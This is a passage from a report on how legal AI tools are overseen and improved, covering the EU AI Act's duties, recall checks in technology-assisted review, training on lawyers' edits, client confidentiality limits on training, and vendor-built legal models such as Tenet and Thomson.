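An oversight body that wants to count errors needs to know the right answers. This is simple for a translated date or a quoted statute, but it may be impossible for a ruling, because law has no standard of correctness outside its own procedures. When a court of appeal reverses a judgment, it makes another decision, which counts because the court has higher authority, not because it has consulted an independent record of what the law required.

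*Judge AI* (2026), a study of a GPT model deciding a case as a judge, finds no objective standard for evaluating the model and notes that researchers usually measure such models by how well they reproduce human decisions. A model that agreed with past rulings 90% of the time would therefore also have reproduced many of the judges' mistakes. Nor can an agreement score replace scrutiny of the decision itself. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), every step of a judicial decision must be open to justification and control, so that the parties, through the appeal courts, and the public can examine and validate the result.

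The philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed with part of this. He held that even hard cases have, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can find (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025, *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*). This may make little practical difference to supervision, because even if Dworkin was right, an oversight body has no list of the right answers.

Steging and Zbiegień's experiment shows that much can depend on whose decision counts as correct. They trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the right to a fair trial. Most cases end with a Chamber of seven judges, but a few reach the Grand Chamber of 17, which may decide differently. They trained one set of models on unaltered Chamber rulings and another only on Grand Chamber rulings, giving more weight to those that resembled Chamber cases.

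The scores for both use a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On Grand Chamber rulings, the Chamber-trained models averaged −5 and the others 23. On Chamber rulings, the Chamber-trained models averaged 14 and the others 1. All four scores are weak, the Grand Chamber test contained only 34 cases, and the results varied widely between training runs. But the choice of which court to treat as correct changed which method looked better, and an oversight body comparing two tools would face the same choice.

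Supporters of individual responsibility can argue that experts shouldn't grade rulings, because if a judgment gets its authority from a judge following the proper procedure, a committee outside the case has no standing to call it an error. *Judge AI* also favors leaving ultimate control with human judges, because a social consensus that a model has learned may later break down. It suggests judicial review of administrative action as a model for how judges could use AI. A reviewing court generally asks whether an agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, and doesn't decide the whole matter again. That would be a fairly light check on AI drafts, and it might miss an argument the tool had left out.

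Supporters of institutional oversight can answer that appeal is already a form of it, since no judge has the last word on every ruling. An oversight body can also identify many faults without a theory of legal truth, such as an overruled case cited as good law or a missing document. A court can test for consistency without knowing the right result by submitting the same facts twice, changing only a party's name, and checking whether the draft changes. The lack of an outside standard limits what an oversight body can measure, but the body can still run checks like these.

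### What the EU AI Act assigns to whom

The AI Act divides supervision among the provider, the deployer and the people the deployer appoints. The full set of duties applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III classes judges' research and decision tools as high-risk, along with tools that others use on a judicial authority's behalf and tools used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

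| Provision | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| Article 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy and security, reduce harmful feedback loops, and guard against data poisoning where appropriate |
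| Article 26 | Deployer | Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep logs; report serious incidents |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |

Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the provider, which must identify suitable measures before putting the system on the market (*Recital 73*). The provider can build some of these into the system, such as a stop button, and leave others to the deployer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present.

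*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes oversight from approval. It says a person in the loop must take part in every decision, while an overseer can intervene without doing so. A judge who clicks "approve" on every draft without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. The paper concludes that good on-the-loop supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than mere human presence in the loop. The US consortium ranks in-the-loop review higher, but it defines "in the loop" as active and engaged review, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

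Article 15 contains the Act's most direct rules on learning from use. A feedback loop arises when a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if judges follow a tool that wrongly favours detention, and their decisions are used to train the next version, the new training data will appear to confirm the error. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk in systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is less clear whether that phrase covers a model with fixed weights that the provider retrains every few months, since each version could count as a new release. Article 15 also requires resilience against interference by unauthorised third parties, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. A lawyer with a valid account who submits dishonest ratings does not clearly fit that description.

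Under Articles 26 and 72, the deployer monitors the system and passes relevant information to the provider, which must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The deployer must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these could help staff reconstruct a fault. But Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and neither article gives an individual judge who gives feedback a right to a reply.

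The Act is compatible with both positions on supervision. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons, so a court cannot simply declare that the institution oversees the tool. But it doesn't require these people to be the judges who use the system. A court could appoint a small team with access to every chamber's logs and still leave each ruling to the judge.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act's division of responsibilities poorly fits the causes of over-reliance. The Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and motivation, working conditions and context contribute to it as well as design. A provider that displays a warning still cannot reduce a judge's caseload, for example. They also expect enforcement to be difficult.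 To prove that a judge relied too heavily on a tool, an authority would need to know what the judge would have decided without it.

The Act also sets no threshold for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works in practice. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes a practical checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, written for EU institutions but useful to other organisations. A checklist can establish that a judge has the authority to override a tool, but only an experiment can show whether the judge recognises when to do so.

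### Tools outside the high-risk class, and the start date

Most legal AI in private practice falls outside the high-risk class because Annex III refers to judicial authorities and dispute resolution. It does not cover a law firm's research assistant, a contract-review tool or a classifier that sorts one party's documents. The same product could be high-risk when a court uses it to analyse a case but not when a lawyer uses it to prepare for the hearing. The lawyer's obligations then come mainly from professional rules.

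Purely ancillary court administration is also outside the class. Recital 61's examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice and AI* questions the exclusion of anonymisation after an Italian case in which, it argues, automatic anonymisation was far from neutral.

Article 6(3) exempts some further systems that would otherwise fall under Annex III, if they pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, or only prepares for an assessment. A tool that sorts incoming filings by type might qualify. Translation is harder to classify, because an error in a translated witness statement can change the judge's findings of fact. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it could not cover a risk score that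 profiles defendants for a judge.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, from September 2026, also treats late 2027 as the end of the gap in enforcement. It argues that until then, contracts are the only thing that might settle whether a human can really take over from the system. A court buying a tool now would need its contract with the vendor to provide for logs, a right to test the tool and a duty to report faults.

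Liability law will not fill much of the gap. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to prove that a technically complex product was defective. But it compensates for injury, property damage and loss of data, which a wrong ruling will seldom cause directly.

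### Whether one reviewer can notice a systematic fault

Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The two positions differ on whether a competent individual can do this from only the cases they review.

An individual reviewer can clearly catch some recurring faults. If a tool applies an old filing deadline in every eviction memo, a housing judge who knows the new deadline will see the mistake in the first memo and suspect a pattern by the third. The judge's expertise matters more than the number of cases, and a general oversight committee might take longer to understand the problem.

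Occasional errors are different, because even a careful reviewer sees too few cases to tell a worse tool from an unlucky year. Suppose a research tool normally makes a serious mistake in 2% of memos, and an update raises the rate to 6%. A judge who reads 50 memos a year and recognises every mistake will find one on average before the update and three after it. But random variation would produce three or more in about 8% of years even if the tool had not changed, and after the update the judge would still find fewer than three in about 42% of years. Forty such judges would read 2,000 memos and expect about 40 mistakes before the update and 120 after it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

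Some faults can be seen only by comparing cases. A tool might summarise landlords' arguments a little more fully than tenants', even though each summary looks fair on its own. A reviewer who reads summaries individually may not notice this, even with more experience.

Pooling reports works only if reviewers recognise the individual mistakes. If none of the forty judges notices that a precedent is missing, the court will receive no complaints about it, even across 2,000 memos. To find the omission, the court would have to ask someone to research a random sample of the questions again without seeing the tool's answers.

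## The case for training models on reviewers' corrections

Lawyers correct a tool's drafts because their clients need the work, whether or not anyone collects the corrections. Advocates of training models on these corrections point out that the experts' time is already paid for and that the changes cluster where the tool performs badly. If the developer discards the corrections, the next version may well repeat the mistakes, and other reviewers will have to fix them again.

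*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for training writing assistants on their users' edits. Developers usually pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, and then have to check the annotators' work. Someone who edits an email intends to send it, and so has a reason to get it right. Better instructions cannot fully replace edits, because users may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them. A partner who rewrites the opening of every memo may struggle to state the rule behind the changes, but a model might learn it from enough examples.

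Some reviewers want their tools to learn in this way. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators in the UK about a planned AI system. Participants wanted it to adapt as offenders' behaviour and official guidance changed, and some said they would happily give feedback it could learn from. One wanted it to adapt when a new kind of information became common, but not from week to week. The interviews do not show whether this feedback would improve the system.

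### Continuous active learning in litigation

Technology-assisted review is the longest-running legal example. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) traces its origins to the US government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Twenty-five archivists and lawyers took six months to review about 200,000 White House emails that matched keywords, and had no time to sample the other 19.8 million. A litigator who had to deal with such collections helped set up the Legal Track, a research programme that ran from 2006 to 2011. Computer scientists tested search methods on mock lawsuits, and experienced litigators decided which documents were relevant. Lawyers first used technology-assisted review in a civil case in 2012.

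In a two-phase review, lawyers train the classifier, stop training, and then review the documents it selects. In continuous active learning, training goes on for as long as the review does. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an automated version:

1. A lawyer finds one relevant document, or the team writes an artificial one from a description of the topic.
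2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily labels them irrelevant. Most documents in a large collection are irrelevant, and the classifier needs examples of both kinds.
3. The classifier trains on these examples and ranks the documents that nobody has reviewed.
4. Lawyers read the highest-ranked batch and code each document as relevant or not. The first batch contains one document, and each later batch is larger than the last by a tenth, rounded up.
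5. The software adds the newly coded documents to the training set, replaces the 100 random ones, retrains the classifier and draws the next batch.

The cycle repeats until the lawyers have found enough relevant documents. Suppose the case concerns a defective valve, and the classifier ranks sales brochures highly because they mention the valve by name. Once the lawyers code a few brochures as irrelevant, similar ones should fall in the ranking. The lawyers had to code those documents anyway, so correcting the classifier takes no extra work.

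### Checking what the review missed

Lawyers searching for documents can badly misjudge when they have found enough. Cormack and Grossman recount an early study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

A review team therefore needs to examine a random sample of the documents it has left out. The excluded documents are called the "null set", and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. The court explained these terms in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a dispute over whether drug-company defendants should have to take such a sample.

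Suppose a collection contains 100,000 documents. Lawyers review 12,000, find 4,500 relevant and stop. They then draw 2,000 at random from the remaining 88,000, and 10 turn out to be relevant. Elusion is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, which implies that the review missed about 440 relevant documents. Estimated recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found, is then

$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 440} \approx 91\%.$$

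That estimate rests on only 10 documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 0.24% to 0.92%, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Recall can also be low even when elusion is low. If the unreviewed pile held 880,000 documents, the same 0.5% elusion would mean 4,400 missed documents and a recall of only about 51%.

A more precise estimate can require lawyers to read many more documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the example of a sample that must contain about 385 relevant documents. If only 1% of the collection is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

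The sample has to be random because the lawyers' own coding covers mostly documents that the classifier ranked highly. Those documents are not typical of the rest, a problem known as selective labels. A category that the classifier never ranks highly may get no labels, so further rounds of training may not reveal the gap.

Some teams recalculate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that such reviews typically fall short of the target, because a lucky run of sample documents can end them early. In their simplest example, a team with a 50% target and a sample of 10 relevant documents would stop at a true recall of about 45% on average. They devise a stopping rule that corrects for this bias. They also find that larger samples usually reduce the total cost,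 because a team with a precise estimate does not have to review thousands of extra documents to be sure of reaching its target.

### How coding errors affect training and the check

Researchers disagree about how much a lawyer's mistakes harm the classifier. *FAST²* (2017), a paper on finding research articles for literature reviews, argues that wrong labels mislead the model and that training can amplify them. It describes a remedy in which two people label every item and a third settles disagreements, but this at least doubles the work.

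Cormack and Grossman (2017) found in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that assessors' labelling errors did little damage to the software's ranking of documents. They simulated reviews of a collection of 567,528 documents, using judgments that human assessors had made years earlier. On one topic, the two assessors would have recognised 34% and 59% of the relevant documents if they had read everything. The software still brought relevant documents to the top at almost the same pace whichever assessor's labels it learned from.

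The errors did far more damage when the assessors decided which documents to keep. Across 49 topics, the software showed the assessors 94% of the relevant documents, and they read about 23,000 documents per topic. But they rejected many of the relevant ones, so final recall was 55%. When a second assessor decided the cases where the first disagreed with the software's ranking, recall rose to 64%. This required only about 750 more judgments per topic.

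This is good evidence that scattered mistakes need not spoil the training, but weaker evidence about mistakes that a whole team shares. If every lawyer wrongly believes that the request excludes text messages, they will all mark text messages as not responsive, and the classifier can learn to rank them low.

Even a single expert is inconsistent. In a second experiment, an archivist reviewed emails from a Virginia governor's administration and re-reviewed a sample at least two years later. On three classification tasks, the documents he selected both times made up 60% to 81% of those he selected at least once.

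Coding errors can distort the check more than the training. In the example, each document in the sample represents 44 in the unreviewed pile. If the lawyer checking the sample correctly identifies the 10 relevant documents but also marks 20 irrelevant ones as relevant, an error rate of 1%, the estimate of missed documents rises from 440 to 1,320 and estimated recall falls from 91% to 77%. If the lawyer instead overlooks five of the 10, estimated recall rises to 95%, so a careless check can make a review look better than it was. Cormack and Grossman report a much larger distortion in the 2009 Legal Track, where the best teams' estimated recall on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after senior litigators settled disputed labels.

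### Scrutiny by opponents and courts

The example also leaves out the 7,500 documents that lawyers read and coded as irrelevant, some of them perhaps wrongly. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois closed this gap in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Under its order, each party that used technology-assisted review had to take three random samples:

- 500 documents coded as relevant;
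- 500 that a person had coded as irrelevant;
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review.

A lawyer who knew the case then had to code all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had coded it before.

Suppose this check finds that 475 of the 500 sampled documents that lawyers marked relevant really are relevant, as are 15 of the 500 they rejected. Scaled up to the 4,500 marked relevant and 7,500 rejected in the example, that means lawyers correctly found 4,275 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 225. Adding the 440 relevant documents that were never reviewed brings the total to 4,940, so estimated recall is about 87%. The order treated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as a pass mark, because the importance of the missed documents also counts.

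The other side received the estimate, a table of the expert's decisions, and any relevant documents in the sample that the first review had missed, except privileged ones. If the parties could not agree that the review was substantially complete, Maura Grossman, the special master appointed by the court to manage such disputes, would decide. Grossman co-authored the research on continuous active learning. A similar protocol applied to reviews done entirely by hand. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defends that approach, arguing that keyword searches and manual review need validation as much as software does.

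Opposing parties in a lawsuit have also helped train a classifier. In litigation over 3M's military earplugs, the two sides couldn't agree how many documents in a sample of discarded ones were relevant. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida, adopted their compromise. After the defendants removed privileged material, both sides would code 1,500 documents to train a new classifier, and the court would settle any disputed labels. 3M would then review the highest-scoring documents in batches of 1,000 and feed its coding back into the classifier. After the first 5,000 documents, if a batch yielded fewer than 45 relevant ones, both sides would check the next 1,000 together. The feedback would then be audited by 3M's opponents, who had a strong interest in finding errors.

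Such a check can reveal problems that recall does not. In a 2018 case about airline fares, United produced 3.5 million documents after its tests had suggested that at least half would be relevant. According to CDS, a litigation-support company, a separate sample showed that the production contained over 97% of the relevant documents but had a precision of only 16.7%. The plaintiffs would have to read about five irrelevant documents for each relevant one. CloudNine's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch* reports that the court gave them six more months.

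Parties often resist this much disclosure. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a guide to the case law that calls disclosure of training sets and coding decisions "one of the most contentious issues" in the field. Courts vary in what they require. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that the court in a 2024 case against Uber ordered disclosure of recall but set no minimum.

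Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal court in California let LinkedIn use Relativity aiR, which reviews documents with generative AI. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for elusion estimates and the number of reviewers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court declines to give generative AI review special scrutiny* (2026), it refused partly because LinkedIn had already met the agreed disclosure terms and partly because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. That puts opponents in a difficult position, since an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find a deficiency.

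### Weekly retraining at LegalSifter

LegalSifter, a contract-review company, applies the argument to a product shared by many customers. Clients, partners and staff can use a feature called the Sifter Trainer to report errors made by the company's models, which are called Sifters. According to *Sifter Training*, an undated page on its website, the company releases improved models every week.

The company reports that its models' F1 scores have risen from around 90% in 2013 to over 97%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. If both are 97%, the tool misses three of every 100 clauses it should find, and three of every 100 it flags are wrong.

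LegalSifter credits the gain to "technology advances and ongoing feedback", so it is unclear how much came from users' reports. Because language technology improved greatly over the same period, a company that ignored feedback would probably have made progress too. The page also leaves out how the company measured the scores, whether the test stayed the same, and who checks a report before training. The example shows that a company can sell a service that it updates frequently from user reports, but it is weak evidence that the reports caused the improvement.

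### One edit as text, preference or cost

An edit to a memo contains more information than an error report on a contract clause, which can be as simple as a label, and it gives developers more choices about how to train on it. Misra and colleagues identify three. A developer can fine-tune the model on the corrected text, treat the original and corrected versions as a preference pair, or measure how much the user changed and train the model to write drafts that need less editing.

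The choice between training on corrected text and training on preference pairs matters when a reviewer fixes only part of a draft. A lawyer might correct a wrong deadline but have no time to repair a confusing paragraph. Training on the corrected text would also teach the model to imitate the confusing paragraph. A preference pair only ranks the corrected draft above the original, without treating it as ideal.

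Misra and colleagues calculate the cost as the number of small changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the draft. Counted in words, correcting a deadline from "six years" to "three years" in a 400-word memo scores 1/400, or 0.0025. Replacing 100 words to suit the partner's style scores 0.25, a hundred times as much, even though the deadline may decide the case. For legal work, a developer would probably need to weight changes by importance.

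They tested the idea on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, and a language model played the user. It had a hidden list of style preferences, such as "respectful" or "professional greeting and closing", and edited each draft to fit them. In some training data, it applied the whole list each time. In the rest, it applied only a random selection, as a busy person might. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each kind of user. They then tested the trained models on 200 new requests, with a simulated user who always applied the whole list. The table gives the average edit cost, where lower is better:

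| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on corrected text almost halved the editing that summaries needed when the edits were complete, but barely helped when they were partial. Training on preference pairs alone made summaries worse in one setting. Combining the two worked best for summaries but did almost nothing for emails after partial edits. The last method tried the trained models on new requests and came to favour whichever one's output needed the least editing. It never had the best result, but it avoided the worst failures.

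Misra and colleagues used the edit cost only to choose between models they had already trained. Reinforcement learning on the cost was difficult to implement, so they did not test it. Some models repeated text until they reached their length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

The experiments show that edits can teach a model a consistent style, but not that lawyers' edits would make it more accurate about the law, because the simulated user had fixed preferences and never misread a statute. The theory behind the methods also assumes that users are more likely to change a worse answer into a better one than the reverse. Real edits can break that assumption, and some may teach a model to invent facts. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

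### A loop for one lawsuit and a loop for every customer

Evidence from technology-assisted review supports training on corrections within a single lawsuit more strongly than training a model shared by all of a vendor's customers. In a lawsuit, the classifier applies one test to a fixed set of documents, and someone has the authority to settle what counts as relevant. Delgado and colleagues found that the Legal Track's organisers came to treat the senior litigator's view as decisive, because that lawyer is responsible for the completeness of the response. Customers of a shared contract tool have no common authority. One company may accept 60-day payment terms and another reject them, so a correction that helps the first can make the tool worse for the second.

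Training a classifier for a single lawsuit also limits the damage from a mistaken label. The mistake can hide documents in that case, but each new case usually brings a new topic and a new collection, and lawyers can train the classifier again from scratch. In a shared model, the same mistake can affect customers who didn't make it and can't see the label that caused it. A shared model could also reveal one client's information to another, or let a malicious contributor influence other people's results.

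Checking a document classifier also differs from checking a shared drafting assistant. Lawyers can sample the documents a classifier rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. A shared drafting assistant has no fixed collection of rejected answers to sample, so its developer needs an evaluation set that covers many kinds of legal work. Opposing parties in a lawsuit have reason to challenge a poor review and can take their objections to a judge, whereas a vendor's customers may never learn that the model was retrained.

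Supporters of shared training can reply that a small firm's own corrections are too few to teach a model much. A sole practitioner might see an unusual indemnity clause once in two years, while a vendor with thousands of customers could collect dozens of examples in a month. A developer could instead train a separate version for each firm to keep one firm's preferences from affecting the others. But this would be less helpful to small firms than to large ones, and small firms gain the most from sharing.

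## The case for keeping client work and feedback out of training

A vendor that pools indemnity clauses from thousands of customers is using material that belongs to those customers' clients, who hired a lawyer for their own case and have seldom agreed to anything more. A correction to legal work usually contains some of the client's information, and a model trained on it may repeat that information to someone else. Opponents of pooled training also argue that a vendor has more control over data it commissions than over data its users send in.

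### Client information in ratings, comments and edits

To use a thumbs-down for preference training, a developer also needs the request and at least one answer. The rating itself reveals almost nothing about the client, but a lawyer's request often sets out the client's whole problem. Comments and edits can reveal more. A lawyer who writes "Wrong, the client signed a side letter in March" has disclosed the side letter. Changing a figure in a draft settlement offer may disclose how much the client would pay or accept.

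A model fine-tuned on client work may offer one client's wording, or even its figures, to a later customer who asks for a similar clause, and neither customer would know. The risk is greater for unusual passages that occur many times in the data. Deleting names helps only partly, because the terms of a large merger can identify the parties to anyone who follows the industry.

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything the lawyer learns while acting for a client. Privilege is narrower. It lets a client refuse to show an opponent or a court their communications with their lawyer, and the client can lose it by sharing those communications with outsiders. How privilege applies to AI tools is still an open question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026).

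To protect confidentiality, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the client's matter into a self-learning tool, meaning one that learns from what users enter. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive, how likely later users are to see that information, and how they could use it against the client. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The requirement also covers a tool that only one firm uses, because a colleague working for another client might receive the information in an answer and pass it on.

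Client consent is hard to collect on the scale that pooled training needs. A vendor deals with the law firm, which would have to ask each client. Some of the information also isn't the client's to release. A litigation file is full of documents from the other side, whose owners never chose the tool.

### *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*

*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* is a lawsuit over injuries that residents blame on emissions from a chemical plant in Kansas City, Kansas. In a *Memorandum and Order* of 25 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas barred both sides from putting any document produced in the case into an "open" AI tool, even if nobody had marked the document confidential, but still allowed closed tools. Smith (2026) explains the difference in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, a post on the blog of Everlaw,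 which sells litigation software. Open tools continually train on what users upload, while the provider of a closed tool keeps the data in a secure environment and promises by contract not to train its public models on it.

An earlier order in the case had set conditions for confidential documents. Each side had to tell the other which AI tool it planned to use, keep the documents in a secure environment and delete them when the case ended. The parties could let a tool train on the documents only if they used that tool exclusively for this lawsuit. The new order extended these conditions to everything the parties produced. It still leaves room for technology-assisted review, where the classifier is used for a single case.

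A party that hands over a privileged document by accident can ordinarily demand it back. The defendants' main argument was that this becomes practically impossible once an open tool has trained on the document. They also feared breaches of European data protection law, since their employees and correspondents had never consented, and attacks on the chemical industry, which the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

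The residents replied that these fears were speculative and that closed tools would cost them more. They also pointed out that they could still post the same non-confidential documents on a website. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell was not persuaded, reasoning that the residents had not quantified the extra cost and that a public AI tool could make documents available on a scale not possible before. She added that a company that expects its opponent to upload everything may hand over less or redact more.

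The website comparison deserves more weight than it got, since nobody can reliably retract a web page once others have copied it. The better distinction is that people usually read a document before publishing it, whereas a party might upload a million pages without reading them.

The order is weak evidence about AI. The defendants offered no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert, and the judge relied partly on the residents' failure to answer the point about clawing documents back. Nobody measured how often a model reveals its training data. The judge also tied the decision to the risks "in this particular case", so it doesn't establish a general ban. The order is better evidence of what courts expect. A vendor that trained a shared model on its customers' litigation files would put those customers in breach of an order like this one.

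Five days later, a federal court in Colorado reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer wanted to use AI in a lawsuit against a large company. The court required any AI provider handling confidential documents to agree by contract to delete them on request. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the court acknowledged that this requirement rules out most free and cheap tools, which may disadvantage people who represent themselves.

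### Simulated matters in place of client files

Vendors can avoid these problems by paying experts to produce the training data. Harvey did this for its model Tenet, which it trained on about 1,750 simulated matters and no customer data. Tenet is based on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for others to download and modify. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, was among those that supplied expert material and reviewed and corrected the computer-generated data.

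Each simulated matter contains a short request, averaging about 50 words and written as if by a partner, together with a folder of documents. Some of the documents matter and some don't, and the legal problems are spread across several files. Harvey describes the training as follows:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts at a matter, searching the folder and writing the finished documents.
2. Another model, Kimi 2.6, grades each attempt against the expert's rubric.
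3. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score.
4. Training makes the attempts that beat the other seven more likely and the weaker ones less likely. If the scores are nearly tied, the grader marks them again, so that random differences in grading have less effect.

On unseen matters from LAB, Harvey's own benchmark, the share of tasks that met every criterion was nine percentage points higher for Tenet than for Kimi K3, or almost double. That implies Kimi K3 succeeded on roughly one matter in ten and Tenet on a little under one in five. On contract tasks, the gain was two points. Harvey used only 50 of these tasks, so that gain amounts to one extra task if each ran once.

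The legal matters used in training are structured like the benchmark, so results on other companies' tests are more informative. Harvey reports substantial gains on two of these tests, which cover corporate law and contract negotiation. On the hard subset of a third, which covers professional reasoning, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant. But the software around the model can also change a score. On the corporate-law test, Kimi K3 without Harvey's training scored 58.8% in the test maker's software and 67.5% in Harvey's. Tenet shows that a vendor can improve a legal model without client work, but Harvey didn't train a second version with client work, so it is unknown whether that would have improved the model more.

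### Thomson and the lawyers who built its standards

Thomson Reuters followed a similar route with Thomson, a model it launched in August 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*) trained the larger version from Qwen 3.5, an openly available model from Alibaba. The company has a large archive of its own, including Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters (2026) states that it doesn't train the model on customer data without explicit consent, presumably the customer's. If the customer is a law firm, Opinion 512 would still require the firm to ask its clients.

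*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes the work of hundreds of subject experts who took part in building Thomson, from setting the training objectives to the final tests. Partner-level lawyers spent months writing rubrics for difficult research questions, where a good answer has 15 necessary parts and a plausible one has nine. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours comparing pairs of answers and choosing which would better serve a particular client at a particular stage of a matter. Recent practitioners contributed commercial judgment. For example, negotiators fight over indemnities in most commercial contracts, but an indemnity in a non-disclosure agreement is almost never the main point, and a tool that flags it as urgent wastes the lawyer's attention.

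Kardos-Nyheim's team could also check its contributors, which a vendor can seldom do with anonymous ratings. It trained the experts on worked examples, measured how far they agreed, and treated a fall in agreement as a sign that the instructions were unclear. But experts still disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal reasoning benchmark on which three experts scored the same answers and differed by an average of nearly two points out of ten.

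Chen and colleagues report that the average score on Harvey's benchmark rose from 70.6% for Qwen 3.5 to 85.7% for Thomson. The average across all their legal tests rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, while the coding score fell from 45.6% to 39.9%. When experts compared answers to legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answer 57% of the time and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 33% of the time, with the rest tied.

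In another headline result, Thomson scored 0.83 on factuality, the share of claims that the cited source supports, against 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading models. The gap partly reflects better sources, because Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law while the other two searched the open web.

The whole project cost about $40 million, including research, staff, computing and experts' pay. The final training run took three weeks and accounted for less than $450,000 of that. Few legal software companies could afford the full sum, which may be one reason some would rather learn from their users. The cost of the final run also gives an idea of how expensive it would be to honour a deletion request, because to be sure of removing one client's document from a model like this, a developer would have to discard the trained version and repeat the run without it.

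### The Trust Team

Thomson Reuters also pays lawyers to find faults in finished products. *The brains behind the bot* (Ashraf, 2025) describes the Trust Team, a group of experienced lawyers who test CoCounsel. They write tasks that resemble real legal work, set out the ideal answer to each, and run the tasks through the product for automated grading. A person then reviews any output that falls short. Ashraf, a head of product at the company, reports more than a million tests but gives no failure rate.

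One example is a tool for drafting discovery requests, the formal demands for information that parties send each other in US litigation. Seven litigators from the Trust Team tested it during development, and 13 editors from Practical Law, the company's guidance service, reviewed its drafts. The editors noticed that the drafts lacked several key definitions and left out requests about interstate commerce and other parties connected to the lawsuit. The developers then changed the requirements for the output.

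Those were omissions, which a busy lawyer is likely to miss. The editors knew what a complete request should contain and had time to check for it. They also found the gaps before any customer relied on the tool, whereas feedback from live use arrives after someone has received a faulty draft.

### A model for one firm

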